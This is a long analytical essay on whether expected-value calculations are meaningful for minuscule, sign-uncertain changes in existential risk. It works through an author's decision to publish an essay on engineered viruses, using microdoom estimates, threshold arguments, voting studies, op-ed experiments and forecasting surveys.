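# Expected value and tiny changes in existential risk when the direction of the effect is unknown

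## The calculation and what could make it meaningless

Suppose an author must decide whether to publish an essay about a catastrophic danger, such as the release of an engineered virus. The essay might persuade a government to prepare, or it might give a dangerous idea to someone who would not otherwise have had it. One essay among thousands will almost certainly change very little either way, but a great deal is at stake. A standard approach in decision theory and ethics is to multiply the essay's effect on the probability of the catastrophe by the value that the catastrophe would destroy. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study by a research organisation that compares charitable projects, describes the value of work against such dangers in these terms. It adds that the size of the change is uncertain, and that some projects may raise the risk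 they aim to lower. It is hard to know whether the product means anything when the change is perhaps a billionth and could go in either direction.

### The risk reduction d

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* distinguished such risks from "endurable" ones. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

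Extinction is the plainest case, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. She also lists catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a nuclear war after which technological civilisation never returns, or a world dictatorship that advanced technology makes permanent. Which of these the author includes may change her answer. An essay that persuades governments to watch every laboratory and every citizen could make extinction less likely but permanent dictatorship so much more likely that total existential risk rises.

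Nobody has a record of past existential catastrophes from which to read off a frequency, so the author has to work with credences. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Write d for the risk reduction:

d = (probability of catastrophe if she does not publish) − (probability of catastrophe if she does)

If the probability is 0.1 without the essay and 0.099999999 with it, d is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If publishing raises the risk, d is negative.

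The word "if" in this definition can be read in two ways, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the catastrophe is given the news that the author published. Causal decision theory uses how likely the catastrophe would be as a result of her publishing. The two usually agree, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

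Some invented numbers show how badly this could distort d. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a dangerous period or a calmer one, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 in the dangerous period and 0.1 in the calmer one. Authors publish warnings with probability 0.6 in dangerous periods and 0.4 in calmer ones, and the warnings have no effect. For an onlooker who knows only this, the probability of catastrophe is 0.16 if a warning appeared and 0.14 if none did. The conditional reading therefore gives an essay with no effect a d of −0.02, which is twenty million times a billionth in magnitude.

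Greaves discusses a similar case in her survey of definitions. Discovering that a dictatorship is permanent would be terrible news, but it would not make the dictatorship permanent. To separate what an event reveals from what it causes, she suggests counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of each world without the event to the worlds that would have resulted had the event happened, without changing beliefs about the event's causes. The author needs d in this causal sense because she wants to know what her essay would do.

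### From a probability to a value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5 units, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella becomes the better choice, with an expected value of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The result therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better.

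For the essay, let p be the probability of catastrophe if it stays in the drawer. Let the world be worth S if humanity avoids the catastrophe and C if it does not. Then:

- expected value of publishing = (1 − p + d)S + (p − d)C
- expected value of not publishing = (1 − p)S + pC
- difference = d(S − C)

If V is the value at stake, S − C, then the author's calculation is d × V, and p no longer appears in it. Given d, she does not need to know whether the danger is one per cent or fifty per cent, or the total value of any possible future. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves makes the general point, against the philosopher Fred Feldman, that comparing two acts requires estimating only the difference between them, which is a far smaller task than estimating the whole expected value of each.

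This calculation assumes that the essay affects only the probability of catastrophe. The essay might also affect what a surviving world is like, for example by making governments more secretive about biology. S would then change too, and the difference would have another term. Publishing may also have ordinary downsides, such as a month of editing. The author can find the sign of d × V from the signs of d and V alone, but she needs the size of the product to weigh it against a month of her time.

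### A model with two outcomes

In reality d could take any of a range of values. Two are enough to show the structure. Suppose that with probability q the essay lowers the risk by an amount a, and that otherwise it raises the risk by an amount b. The expected risk reduction is

expected d = qa − (1 − q)b

This is zero when qa equals (1 − q)b, so the break-even value is q = b/(a + b). If the possible benefit and harm are the same size, the essay needs a better than even chance of helping. If the harm is three times as large as the benefit, it needs more than a 75 per cent chance. Publishing can therefore be the worse act even when the essay is more likely to help than to harm.

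Now set a and b both at 10⁻⁹, a placeholder until there is some estimate of what one text can do, and let the author lean very slightly towards thinking that the essay helps, with q = 0.505. Then

expected d = 0.505 × 10⁻⁹ − 0.495 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹

Multiplying this by the 8 billion people now alive, and assuming for simplicity that the catastrophe would kill all of them, gives an expected 0.08 of a life saved. At q = 0.495, publishing instead loses 0.08 of a life in expectation. The two values of q differ by one percentage point, and it is hard to imagine an author who could tell by introspection whether her credence was above or below 0.5.

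The relative sizes of a and b matter just as much. If q stays at 0.505, the expected value becomes negative once the possible harm is about two per cent larger than the possible benefit. If the harm is three per cent larger, the expected gain of 0.08 of a life becomes an expected loss of roughly 0.04 of a life.

The essay in the example will either raise or lower the risk by 10⁻⁹, which means 8 lives lost or saved in expectation. The author doesn't know which, and averaging over her doubt gives 10⁻¹¹, so that figure is not a prediction of how much the essay will change the risk.

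The calculation uses two kinds of probability. The billionths are changes in the chance of catastrophe, the kind of chance President Kennedy meant when he put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves argues that such a statement can describe a real chance even if the underlying physics is deterministic. The second kind is q, the author's credence about which change her essay would make.

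Adding a third possibility, that the essay has no effect, makes the expected d smaller but doesn't change its sign. If the author gives this possibility a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 between the other two as before, the expected d shrinks to 10⁻¹², or 0.008 of a life. The break-even point within the remaining 0.1 also stays the same.

### Two unknown signs

The calculation multiplies d by V, and so far only the sign of d (whether it is positive or negative) has been in doubt. The sign of V can be in doubt too. The forum post *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism* states this as a small theorem. The expected value of the future is the probability of survival times the value of the future given survival, plus the probability of extinction times the value given extinction. If the value given survival is lower than the value given extinction, raising the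 probability of survival lowers the expected value of the future.

On almost any view, the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive would be a disaster. The doubt is about whether preventing extinction is good overall, once later generations and other species are counted. Greaves gives several reasons for this doubt. Premature extinction is naturally an enormous loss on a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but the implications of "person-affecting" views are less clear. These are roughly views on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness are also less likely to count extinction as bad. And some writers hold that humans do so much harm to other animals that our early disappearance would be a net gain. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* develops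 doubts of this kind in reply to Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had argued that the expected value of reducing extinction risk is positive.

Defining an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future does not remove the problem. Avoiding such a catastrophe would then be good by definition, but the author would still have to ask whether the extinction she is writing about counts as one.

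The two doubts call for different evidence. Whether the essay lowers the risk is an empirical question about how readers, governments and laboratories behave, while whether avoiding the catastrophe has positive total value depends partly on what the future will contain and partly on ethics. An author could be sure of one answer and unsure of the other. If the essay raises the risk and survival would be worse than extinction, both signs are negative and their product is positive, so the essay does good unintentionally.

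Multiplying the expected d by the expected V gives the right answer only if the two are uncorrelated. Rethink Priorities raises this problem about its own computer model of charitable projects, which draws each uncertain quantity independently. If efforts to reduce risk were more likely to backfire in the worlds with the most value at stake, where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative. In the running example, even a very small correlation would flip the sign of the expected value. The value at stake would need to be only three per cent larger in the cases where the essay does harm, which has the same effect as making the harm itself three per cent larger.

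### Three senses of "meaningful"

Someone who calls a calculation like the author's meaningless could mean at least three things: the number is not well defined, no evidence supports it, or it cannot guide a choice.

An expected value is well defined if the inputs determine it, which they may not do even when every probability and payoff is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the Pasadena game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n dollars, which the player wins when n is odd and loses when n is even. The probability of needing n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so the outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Rearranging the terms of this series can make it sum to any total, so the game has no expected value. The essay model has two outcomes and a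 finite value at stake, so its 0.08 is well defined. It would not be if the author could not settle on a single q and had to represent her state of mind with a set of probabilities.

Whether evidence supports the probability is a separate question. The formula gives the same result for 0.505 whether that figure comes from a study of how readers respond to warnings or has no basis. The same distinction applies to a larger model from Rethink Priorities, in which a project may lower existential risk or accidentally raise it. When the model included a long future, the estimated value switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 samples per run. The estimate stabilised with billions of samples, so the expected value did exist and the swings came from limited computing power. The more serious worry is about the inputs, and more samples would not address it.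 Rethink Priorities concedes that putting a probability distribution on something one knows nothing about can replace the ignorance with a somewhat arbitrary choice, and give false confidence that the model has accounted for that ignorance.

Whether a number can guide a choice depends partly on what the choice is supposed to achieve. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves calls one act objectively better than another, as far as consequences go, if its consequences are in fact better, and subjectively better if its expected value is higher by the agent's credences at the time. The author must choose before she can learn which act is objectively better. She can still choose the subjectively better act, and she needs only some credence to do so. Greaves describes a sceptic who sees no special difficulty here. On the sceptic's view, a rational person settles on credences by whatever means, compares expected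 values and acts, so a q of 0.505 is enough to guide the choice even if hardly any evidence supports it.

Conversely, someone can accept the evidence for an expected value and still not be guided by it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of choosing between a 99 per cent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. The expected numbers of lives saved are 9.9 and 12. A person may accept both figures and still choose the near-certain rescue because she rejects the rule that the option with the higher expected value should win.

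A choice can be clear even when the options have no expected value. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with one dollar added to every payoff. Neither game has an expected value, but the Altadena game pays more however the coin lands, so it seems better to play. The author can't make such a comparison, because publishing is better in some of the cases she can imagine and worse in others.

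## How much one text could change the risk

The running example assumed that the essay changes the risk by 10⁻⁹ in one direction or the other, but nothing so far supports that number. To improve on it, an author could estimate how much a whole field of work changes the risk and divide by the number of contributions. She could also multiply the chance that her essay changes a decision by how much that decision would change the risk. Both calculations rely mostly on guesses, though experiments on readers can replace a few of them.

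### Dividing a total among contributions

Some people who worry about catastrophe from AI have estimated how much one career could change the risk, measured in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The essay's figure of 10⁻⁹ is a thousandth of a microdoom.

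One set of models, which comes with a warning that it is extremely naive, estimates how many microdooms one more AI safety researcher averts. It takes for granted that AI poses an existential risk of more than 20 per cent. In the main version 350 people work on the problem now, the ideal number would be 100,000, and a field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. Each newcomer adds less than the one before, because the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce n:

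reduction = 0.2 × ln(n) / ln(100,000)

The 351st researcher then contributes

0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496

which matches the published result of 49 microdooms per career. The answer depends heavily on how many people are already at work. With 3,500 researchers instead of 350, a newcomer would avert only about 5 microdooms.

The formula also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, or roughly 290 microdooms each on average. That is six times what the next person adds, so a field's average achievement per person can badly overstate what one more contribution is worth. The formula also gives strange results for very small fields, where the first researcher achieves nothing and the second lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

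A linear version assumes no diminishing returns. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowered the risk by 10 points, each newcomer would avert 0.1/9,650, or about 10 microdooms. Another version assumes that some people avert much more than others. In it, the current 350 people lower the risk by 10 points in total, and a tenth of them account for nine tenths of that reduction, following a Pareto distribution, a skewed curve often used to describe wealth. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31, and even the 90th percentile, at 269, is below the mean. A person who has no idea where she would fall in this distribution should use the mean, although she will very probably avert less.

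None of these models could have given a negative answer, because each starts from a total reduction in risk and divides it up. If the total were a 10-point increase, the same arithmetic would have the average researcher adding 286 microdooms. Even a net reduction doesn't show how many people raise the risk. Suppose all 350 researchers change the risk by the same amount, with 55 per cent lowering it and 45 per cent raising it, and the net result is still a 10-point reduction. Each person then changes the risk by about 2,860 microdooms, ten times the average net reduction per person.

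Estimating the effect of one text from the effect of a career takes two more assumptions. Suppose all of the researcher's effect comes from writing, and they publish about one text a month for 40 years, or roughly 500 in all. Under the logarithmic model, each text lowers the risk by about 10⁻⁷. But other people would have made many of the same points. If their writing would have produced 99 per cent of the effect anyway, the text itself lowers the risk by about 10⁻⁹, which matches the placeholder.

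| Model | One career, in microdooms | One text out of 500 | After 99% replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pareto, median | 31 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 49 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Pareto, mean | 286 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The replacement figure is probably the weakest number here. At 90 per cent the logarithmic result would be 10⁻⁸, and at 99.9 per cent it would be 10⁻¹⁰. Applying the figure to the logarithmic model may also count the same effect twice, since returns in that model may diminish partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The other numbers come from a different field than engineered viruses, so an author writing about those would need estimates of the workforce size and total risk reduction for biological risk.

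Texts probably differ in their effect as much as careers do. If a tenth of them account for nine tenths of the total effect, a text in that top tenth averts 9 × 10⁻⁹ on average, and a text outside it about 10⁻¹⁰. An author who can't tell beforehand which group her essay belongs to should still use the mean of 10⁻⁹. If she knows that it will appear on a site with forty readers, she should use a lower figure.

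### Tipping a decision

Dividing the total effect by the number of texts makes sense if each text adds a little to that total. But a government either restricts the sale of synthetic DNA or it doesn't, and almost no essay on the subject will change that decision.

*Do I Make a Difference?* by the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the general problem. Consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, condemns an act only when it makes a difference, but many collective harms come from acts that individually seem to make none. Buying a chicken is an example, since no farm will raise fewer birds because one customer didn't buy one.

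Kagan answers that such cases usually contain a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 100, so every hundredth sale triggers another order. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the deaths of 100 chickens. Her purchase therefore causes one death in expectation, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird individually.

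The argument carries over to the essay. Suppose a government will act once a certain number of texts have appeared, and that this number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to M. Acting would lower the risk by T. However many texts other people have written, provided there are fewer than M, the chance that hers is the one that reaches the threshold is 1/M, so

expected d = T/M

This is the total effect divided by the number of contributions. With the invented values M = 100,000 and T = 10⁻⁴, it is 10⁻⁹ again, but here it means the essay has a 1 in 100,000 chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 and otherwise does nothing.

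This reasoning depends on the threshold being equally likely to lie anywhere. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) argues against Kagan, Peter Singer and others who rely on expected consequences in this way. He objects that real supply chains contain buffers. Shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers absorb small changes in orders, so a customer may have good reason to think that demand is far from the level at which anyone would respond.

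A buffer can greatly reduce the expected effect of buying one less chicken. In an invented example, a shop sells 150 chickens a week on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and its owner will cancel a crate of 100 only if sales fall to 100. One customer's decision not to buy a chicken matters only if everyone else's purchases bring sales to exactly the right number. If weekly sales follow a normal curve, the chance of that is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 1 in 100, so the expected saving falls from one chicken to 0.000015 of a chicken.

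Defenders of the threshold argument can reply that production follows demand in the long run. If most purchases have less than the average effect, a few must have far more, and a customer who can't tell which kind hers is should expect the average. This seems right for a customer who doesn't know how close sales are to the threshold. It does not apply to one who knows that sales are five standard deviations away from it.

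Kagan's argument also works better for some thresholds than for others. In *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, Mösenbacher considers whether consequentialists can cope with overdetermination, where an outcome has more than enough causes, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. The paper defends a version of Kagan's argument but distinguishes periodic thresholds from singular ones. The butcher's crates are periodic, because another threshold comes after every 100 sales. A law restricting DNA synthesis is closer to a singular threshold. The number of essays on the subject may never come close to what is needed to bring the law about, or may have passed it years ago.

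### The chance of a decisive vote

Elections also have a single threshold, and polls show roughly how close the result will be to it. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 presidential election, using state forecasts made a week earlier. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be needed to win the electoral college by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The chance was 1 in 60 million for an average American voter, and about 1 in 10 million for a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado.

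Other people put the chance of a decisive vote as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman presents a short argument against them by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord assumes a single-level election and a probability distribution over vote shares with only one peak. Let u be the underdog's probability of winning and n the number of voters. If the peak lies on the favourite's side, the curve can only fall as the underdog's share rises from one half to one. The area under that stretch is u and its width is one half, so the curve must be at least 2u high where it starts. A tie takes up a width of about 1/n, so the chance of a decisive vote is at least about 2u/n. (If the peak lies on the underdog's side, the same reasoning applied to the favourite gives an even higher bound.)

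This lower bound is 1/n in an even race, and still a fifth of that if the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Ord concludes that the expected value of voting need not shrink as the electorate grows, because the number of people affected rises with n while the chance of being decisive falls only in proportion to 1/n.

A number like 10⁻⁹⁰ can come from treating a forecast as certain. In an election with 100,000 voters, if each votes for the favourite independently with a probability known to be exactly 0.51, the chance of a tie is about 5 × 10⁻¹². If the favourite's share is instead equally likely to be anything from 46 to 56 per cent, the expected share is still 51 per cent, but the chance of a tie is 1 in 10,000, about twenty million times higher. With more voters or a larger lead, the first method soon gives absurdly small results.

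Sometimes, however, the result really is settled in advance. Gelman expects 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in a presidential election, and puts the probability of a tie there at much less than 1 in 20 million. Ord's bound allows for this because u is tiny in California. One of Gelman's commenters imagines an intelligence analyst who believes that Florida is evenly split, and then discovers that a foreign power has corrupted the voting machines. Her estimate of the chance that her vote will be decisive drops from perhaps 10⁻⁷ to zero, although nothing about the voters has changed. The essay's author could be in a similar position if the officials who decide about biological research ignore everything that people publish.

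A threshold doesn't have to be sharp for the argument to work. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Al Franken trailed by 215 votes after the first count, led by 225 after a recount, and finally won by 312 out of about 2.8 million. With so many disputed ballots, no single vote obviously decided it. But if the possibility of a recount makes the chance of victory rise gradually over a range of 1,000 votes, each vote in that range changes the chance by about a thousandth. Compared with a sharp threshold, a vote matters at a thousand times as many margins but has a thousandth of the effect at each, so its expected effect is about the same. Likewise, the essay could matter without being the one text that changes a minister's mind.

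### How overdetermined the catastrophe is

Ord's bound assumes a single peak, which is harder to accept for existential risk. Suppose the author gives a probability of 49.95 per cent to a world in which governments will prepare for an engineered virus whatever anyone writes, and another 49.95 per cent to one in which they will ignore every warning. The number of essays matters only in the remaining 0.1 per cent. Her curve then has two peaks with almost nothing between them. She is as uncertain about the outcome as a voter in a close race, but her T/M falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹².

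People who work on AI risk disagree about how large that middle region is. In one online exchange, a researcher supposed that if humanity is now heading for disaster, the probability that random quantum events would save the people alive today is well below 2⁻⁷⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻²³). His critics answered that he could not believe this and still think his own work worthwhile, because a single quantum event can affect who is born decades later. If his existence lowers the risk by even 1 in 10 billion, they argued, an event that decides whether someone like him exists must change the risk by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. He replied that the outcome may already be physically determined, though nobody knows which way, and that he has reason to act because of the worlds in which survival still depends on his choices. He conceded that his critics were right about some worlds he considered plausible.

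Determined outcomes are easily confused with overdetermined ones in this dispute. An outcome can be determined by the laws of physics and still depend on what the author does, because her decision is one of the causes. An overdetermined outcome would be the same whether or not she published. Her uncertainty about whether doom or safety is overdetermined adds nothing to the expected d, since d is zero in both cases. Only her credence that publishing could change the outcome contributes to it.

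Estimates of that last quantity differ widely. The critics' 1 in 10 billion for a whole life's work was only a lower bound assumed for the sake of argument, but it is about 500,000 times smaller than the 49 microdooms of the logarithmic model. Gelman, writing about voting, argues that such differences can matter. The psychologist Paul Meehl held that the chance of casting a decisive vote is below 0.0001 and can be ignored. Gelman disagrees because the probability is multiplied by a very large number, so 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ can lead to different decisions.

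### From readers to decisions

Both methods leave out how an essay would affect the risk. It would have to reach readers and change what some of them believe or do. Their changed opinions would then have to affect a decision by a government, company or laboratory, and that decision would have to affect the risk. Researchers have measured the early steps with randomised experiments.

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five real op-eds or nothing, then gave everyone the same survey. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on rail spending, climate change, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. One sample came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The other consisted of people with some professional connection to policy, such as journalists,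 congressional staff and think-tank scholars, who saw only four of the op-eds. According to the paper's *Errata*, the average effects were 0.52 standard deviations among the 3,571 Mechanical Turk participants and 0.28 among the 2,181 professionals.

These are large effects for something that takes two to four minutes to read. If we count a reader as agreeing with the author when her answers fall on the author's side of the midpoint of the unexposed public group, the pieces raised agreement by 20 percentage points among the public and by 12 among the professionals. Coppock and colleagues had not chosen this measure in advance, and the results vary somewhat with the cutoff. About half of the original effect remained after ten days, and a survey of the public after a month found little further decline. Democrats moved in the same direction as Republicans, though on average somewhat less.

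The effect on national opinion is much smaller. Coppock and colleagues estimate that a piece in a major newspaper reaches about 400,000 people, and that even a very successful one reaches only about 0.2 per cent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion shifts by 0.02 percentage points. They also think their experiments may give an upper bound on the effect, because outside a survey people skip articles that look boring or disagreeable, read less carefully, and often see the opposing argument on the same page. People are also less likely to open an essay on an obscure website. Other experiments have found that people tend to avoid unfamiliar news sources, although those who do read them respond about as much as they would to an established outlet.

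A text might also matter by getting other people to talk. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. In each of 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, ran the articles in one of them, chosen at random, and compared the number of Twitter posts between the two weeks.

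About three extra articles produced 13,166 extra posts in the policy area over the week, or some 4,500 per article. That was 62.7 per cent of one day's normal volume, or 10.4 per cent of the week's. The increase had disappeared by about the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed may have become more willing to say so. The result is still a reason to be careful with Coppock and colleagues' figure of 0.02 points, which leaves out everyone who hears the argument from a reader.

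A newer study found much less persuasion. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran four experiments on the German news site Focus Online, each with between 3,251 and 4,296 participants. Visitors who agreed to take part saw a copy of the home page with either a true or a false story on crime, unemployment, renewable energy or the gender pay gap. In the crime experiment, 68.5 per cent of those who saw the true story correctly answered that crime had fallen, against 35.2 per cent of those who saw the false one. Sponsored content from an invented outlet had a smaller effect of 23.7 percentage points. But the effects on political attitudes and policy preferences were approximately zero on all four topics.

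The two sets of results are compatible. The opinion pieces argued for a policy at length, and the survey then asked about closely related matters. The German participants saw only a headline and a few sentences of statistics, and the experiment ended as soon as they tried to click or scroll. Reading that crime is falling gives someone no argument about facial recognition in public places, which was the policy question. An essay that argues for a particular precaution is more like an opinion piece, while one that only reports how dangerous a virus could be may teach readers a fact without changing their views on policy.

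These studies measured survey answers and social media posts. The professionals in the American experiment included people who work for legislators, but Coppock and colleagues recorded only their opinions, not whether any of them later drafted a bill differently. Any estimate of the effect on existential risk therefore has to assume the remaining steps. Suppose an opinion piece reaches 0.2 per cent of adults and changes the minds of a tenth of them, and half of that change lasts. Public agreement rises by 10⁻⁴, or 0.01 percentage points. Assume, generously, that the probability of a new safety law rises by the same amount, and that the law would lower existential risk by 10⁻⁴. The piece then has a d of 10⁻⁸. An essay with 4,000 readers instead of 400,000 would have a d of 10⁻¹⁰.

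For that smaller essay, a single well-placed reader could matter more than the public. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the official who will settle the question reads it, and a 6 per cent chance that it changes her mind lastingly, the same law gives a d of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The 6 per cent has some support, since it is half of the 12-point effect on professionals. The chance that she reads the essay and the size of the law's effect are guesses, as is the assumption that the law would lower the risk at all. In the experiments, readers tended to move towards the writer's view, but d is positive only if acting on that view makes a catastrophe less likely.

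## Whether so small an effect can be estimated

An author who arrives at 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁸ by multiplying guesses could, in principle, get a better estimate from an experiment, but it would require a large number of worlds like ours. She would publish the essay in half of them, withhold it in the other half, and compare the number of catastrophes after a century or so.

Suppose the risk without the essay is 10 per cent and the essay lowers it by 10⁻⁹. With n worlds in each arm of the experiment, the difference between the two observed frequencies has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n). By the usual convention, an experiment is big enough if it has an 80 per cent chance of finding a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

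n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / (10⁻⁹)² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸

Detecting so small an effect would take 1.4 quintillion worlds in each arm, or 175 million for every person now alive. Larger effects would take fewer worlds. A full microdoom would take 1.4 trillion in each arm, and a whole field of work that cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10 would take about 200. There is only one world, so direct evidence is missing for large effects on existential risk as well as for tiny ones.

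People can sometimes know a tiny probability without observing any frequencies. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats a remark by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that if nobody could correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, nobody could run a lottery. Lottery organisers know the odds because they know how many balls are in the machine. Nobody understands nearly as well how an essay might lead to a catastrophe, so its author has to rely on judgement, or on a model that she has reason to distrust.

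### Asking people for a number

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were specialists in those threats and "superforecasters", generalists who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. The two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent among the specialists and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, it was 5 per cent.

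The Institute then asked members of the public sample again, this time having them fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten example probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median for extinction fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

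Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Institute's post about the tournament, disagreed about the cause. One thought percentages draw people towards numbers from 1 to 99. Another suspected the examples, several of which were extremely unlikely events, and proposed showing people the same unlikely events as percentages and more likely events as odds. The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, most respondents can't have had a stable credence that the survey merely recorded. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, expected a weaker effect among experts, who had thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but as a critic replied, an effect a thousand times weaker would still leave estimates differing by a factor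 of several hundred.

The participants in the tournament disagreed by similar amounts even when they answered the same question. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of their forecasts, reports that after removing zeros, the 95th percentile of the answers is between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th across four categories of extinction risk. It also pools the answers using several common averaging methods, and the highest pooled figure is between 12 and 179 times the lowest.

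Forecasters of elections or the weather can find out how accurate they are, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. For probabilities around a billionth, even fast feedback would hardly help. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that events a forecaster rates at 10⁻⁹ happen no more often than that would take about 3 billion such forecasts without a single event. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better methods of eliciting low probabilities among five topics for future research.

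*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* draws a harsher conclusion from this lack of grounding. Most familiar probabilities come from an established method, so people tend to trust a risk with a number on it more than one without, though the number may be only a guess. A policymaker who acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to the public, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. This argument concerns public justification, and an author deciding whether to publish her own essay has less to justify. She still needs some reason to prefer an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to one of 10⁻¹², and a survey of other people's unexplained numbers would not give her one.

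However, she may not need to know the total risk. According to Greaves's reply to Feldman, she needs to know only the difference that publishing makes. She can therefore consider how her essay would affect its readers, a law and a laboratory without first deciding whether the risk of extinction is 6 per cent or 1 per cent.

Greaves is right that the author can skip a large part of the problem, but not all of it. The level of risk still limits d, because an essay can't remove more risk than there is. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 15 million, d is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and an essay with a d of 10⁻⁹ would remove 1.5 per cent of the total risk, which hardly anyone would believe of one essay. And if the essay helps to pass a law that removes a fixed fraction of the risk, d is proportional to the total, so the two median answers from the public would give values of d that differ by a factor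 of 750,000.

### When a model is less reliable than its answer

A model of the essay's effect would at least make the author's reasons explicit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg ask what such a model is worth when the probability it produces is very small. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

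P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the second term is 10⁻⁶. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

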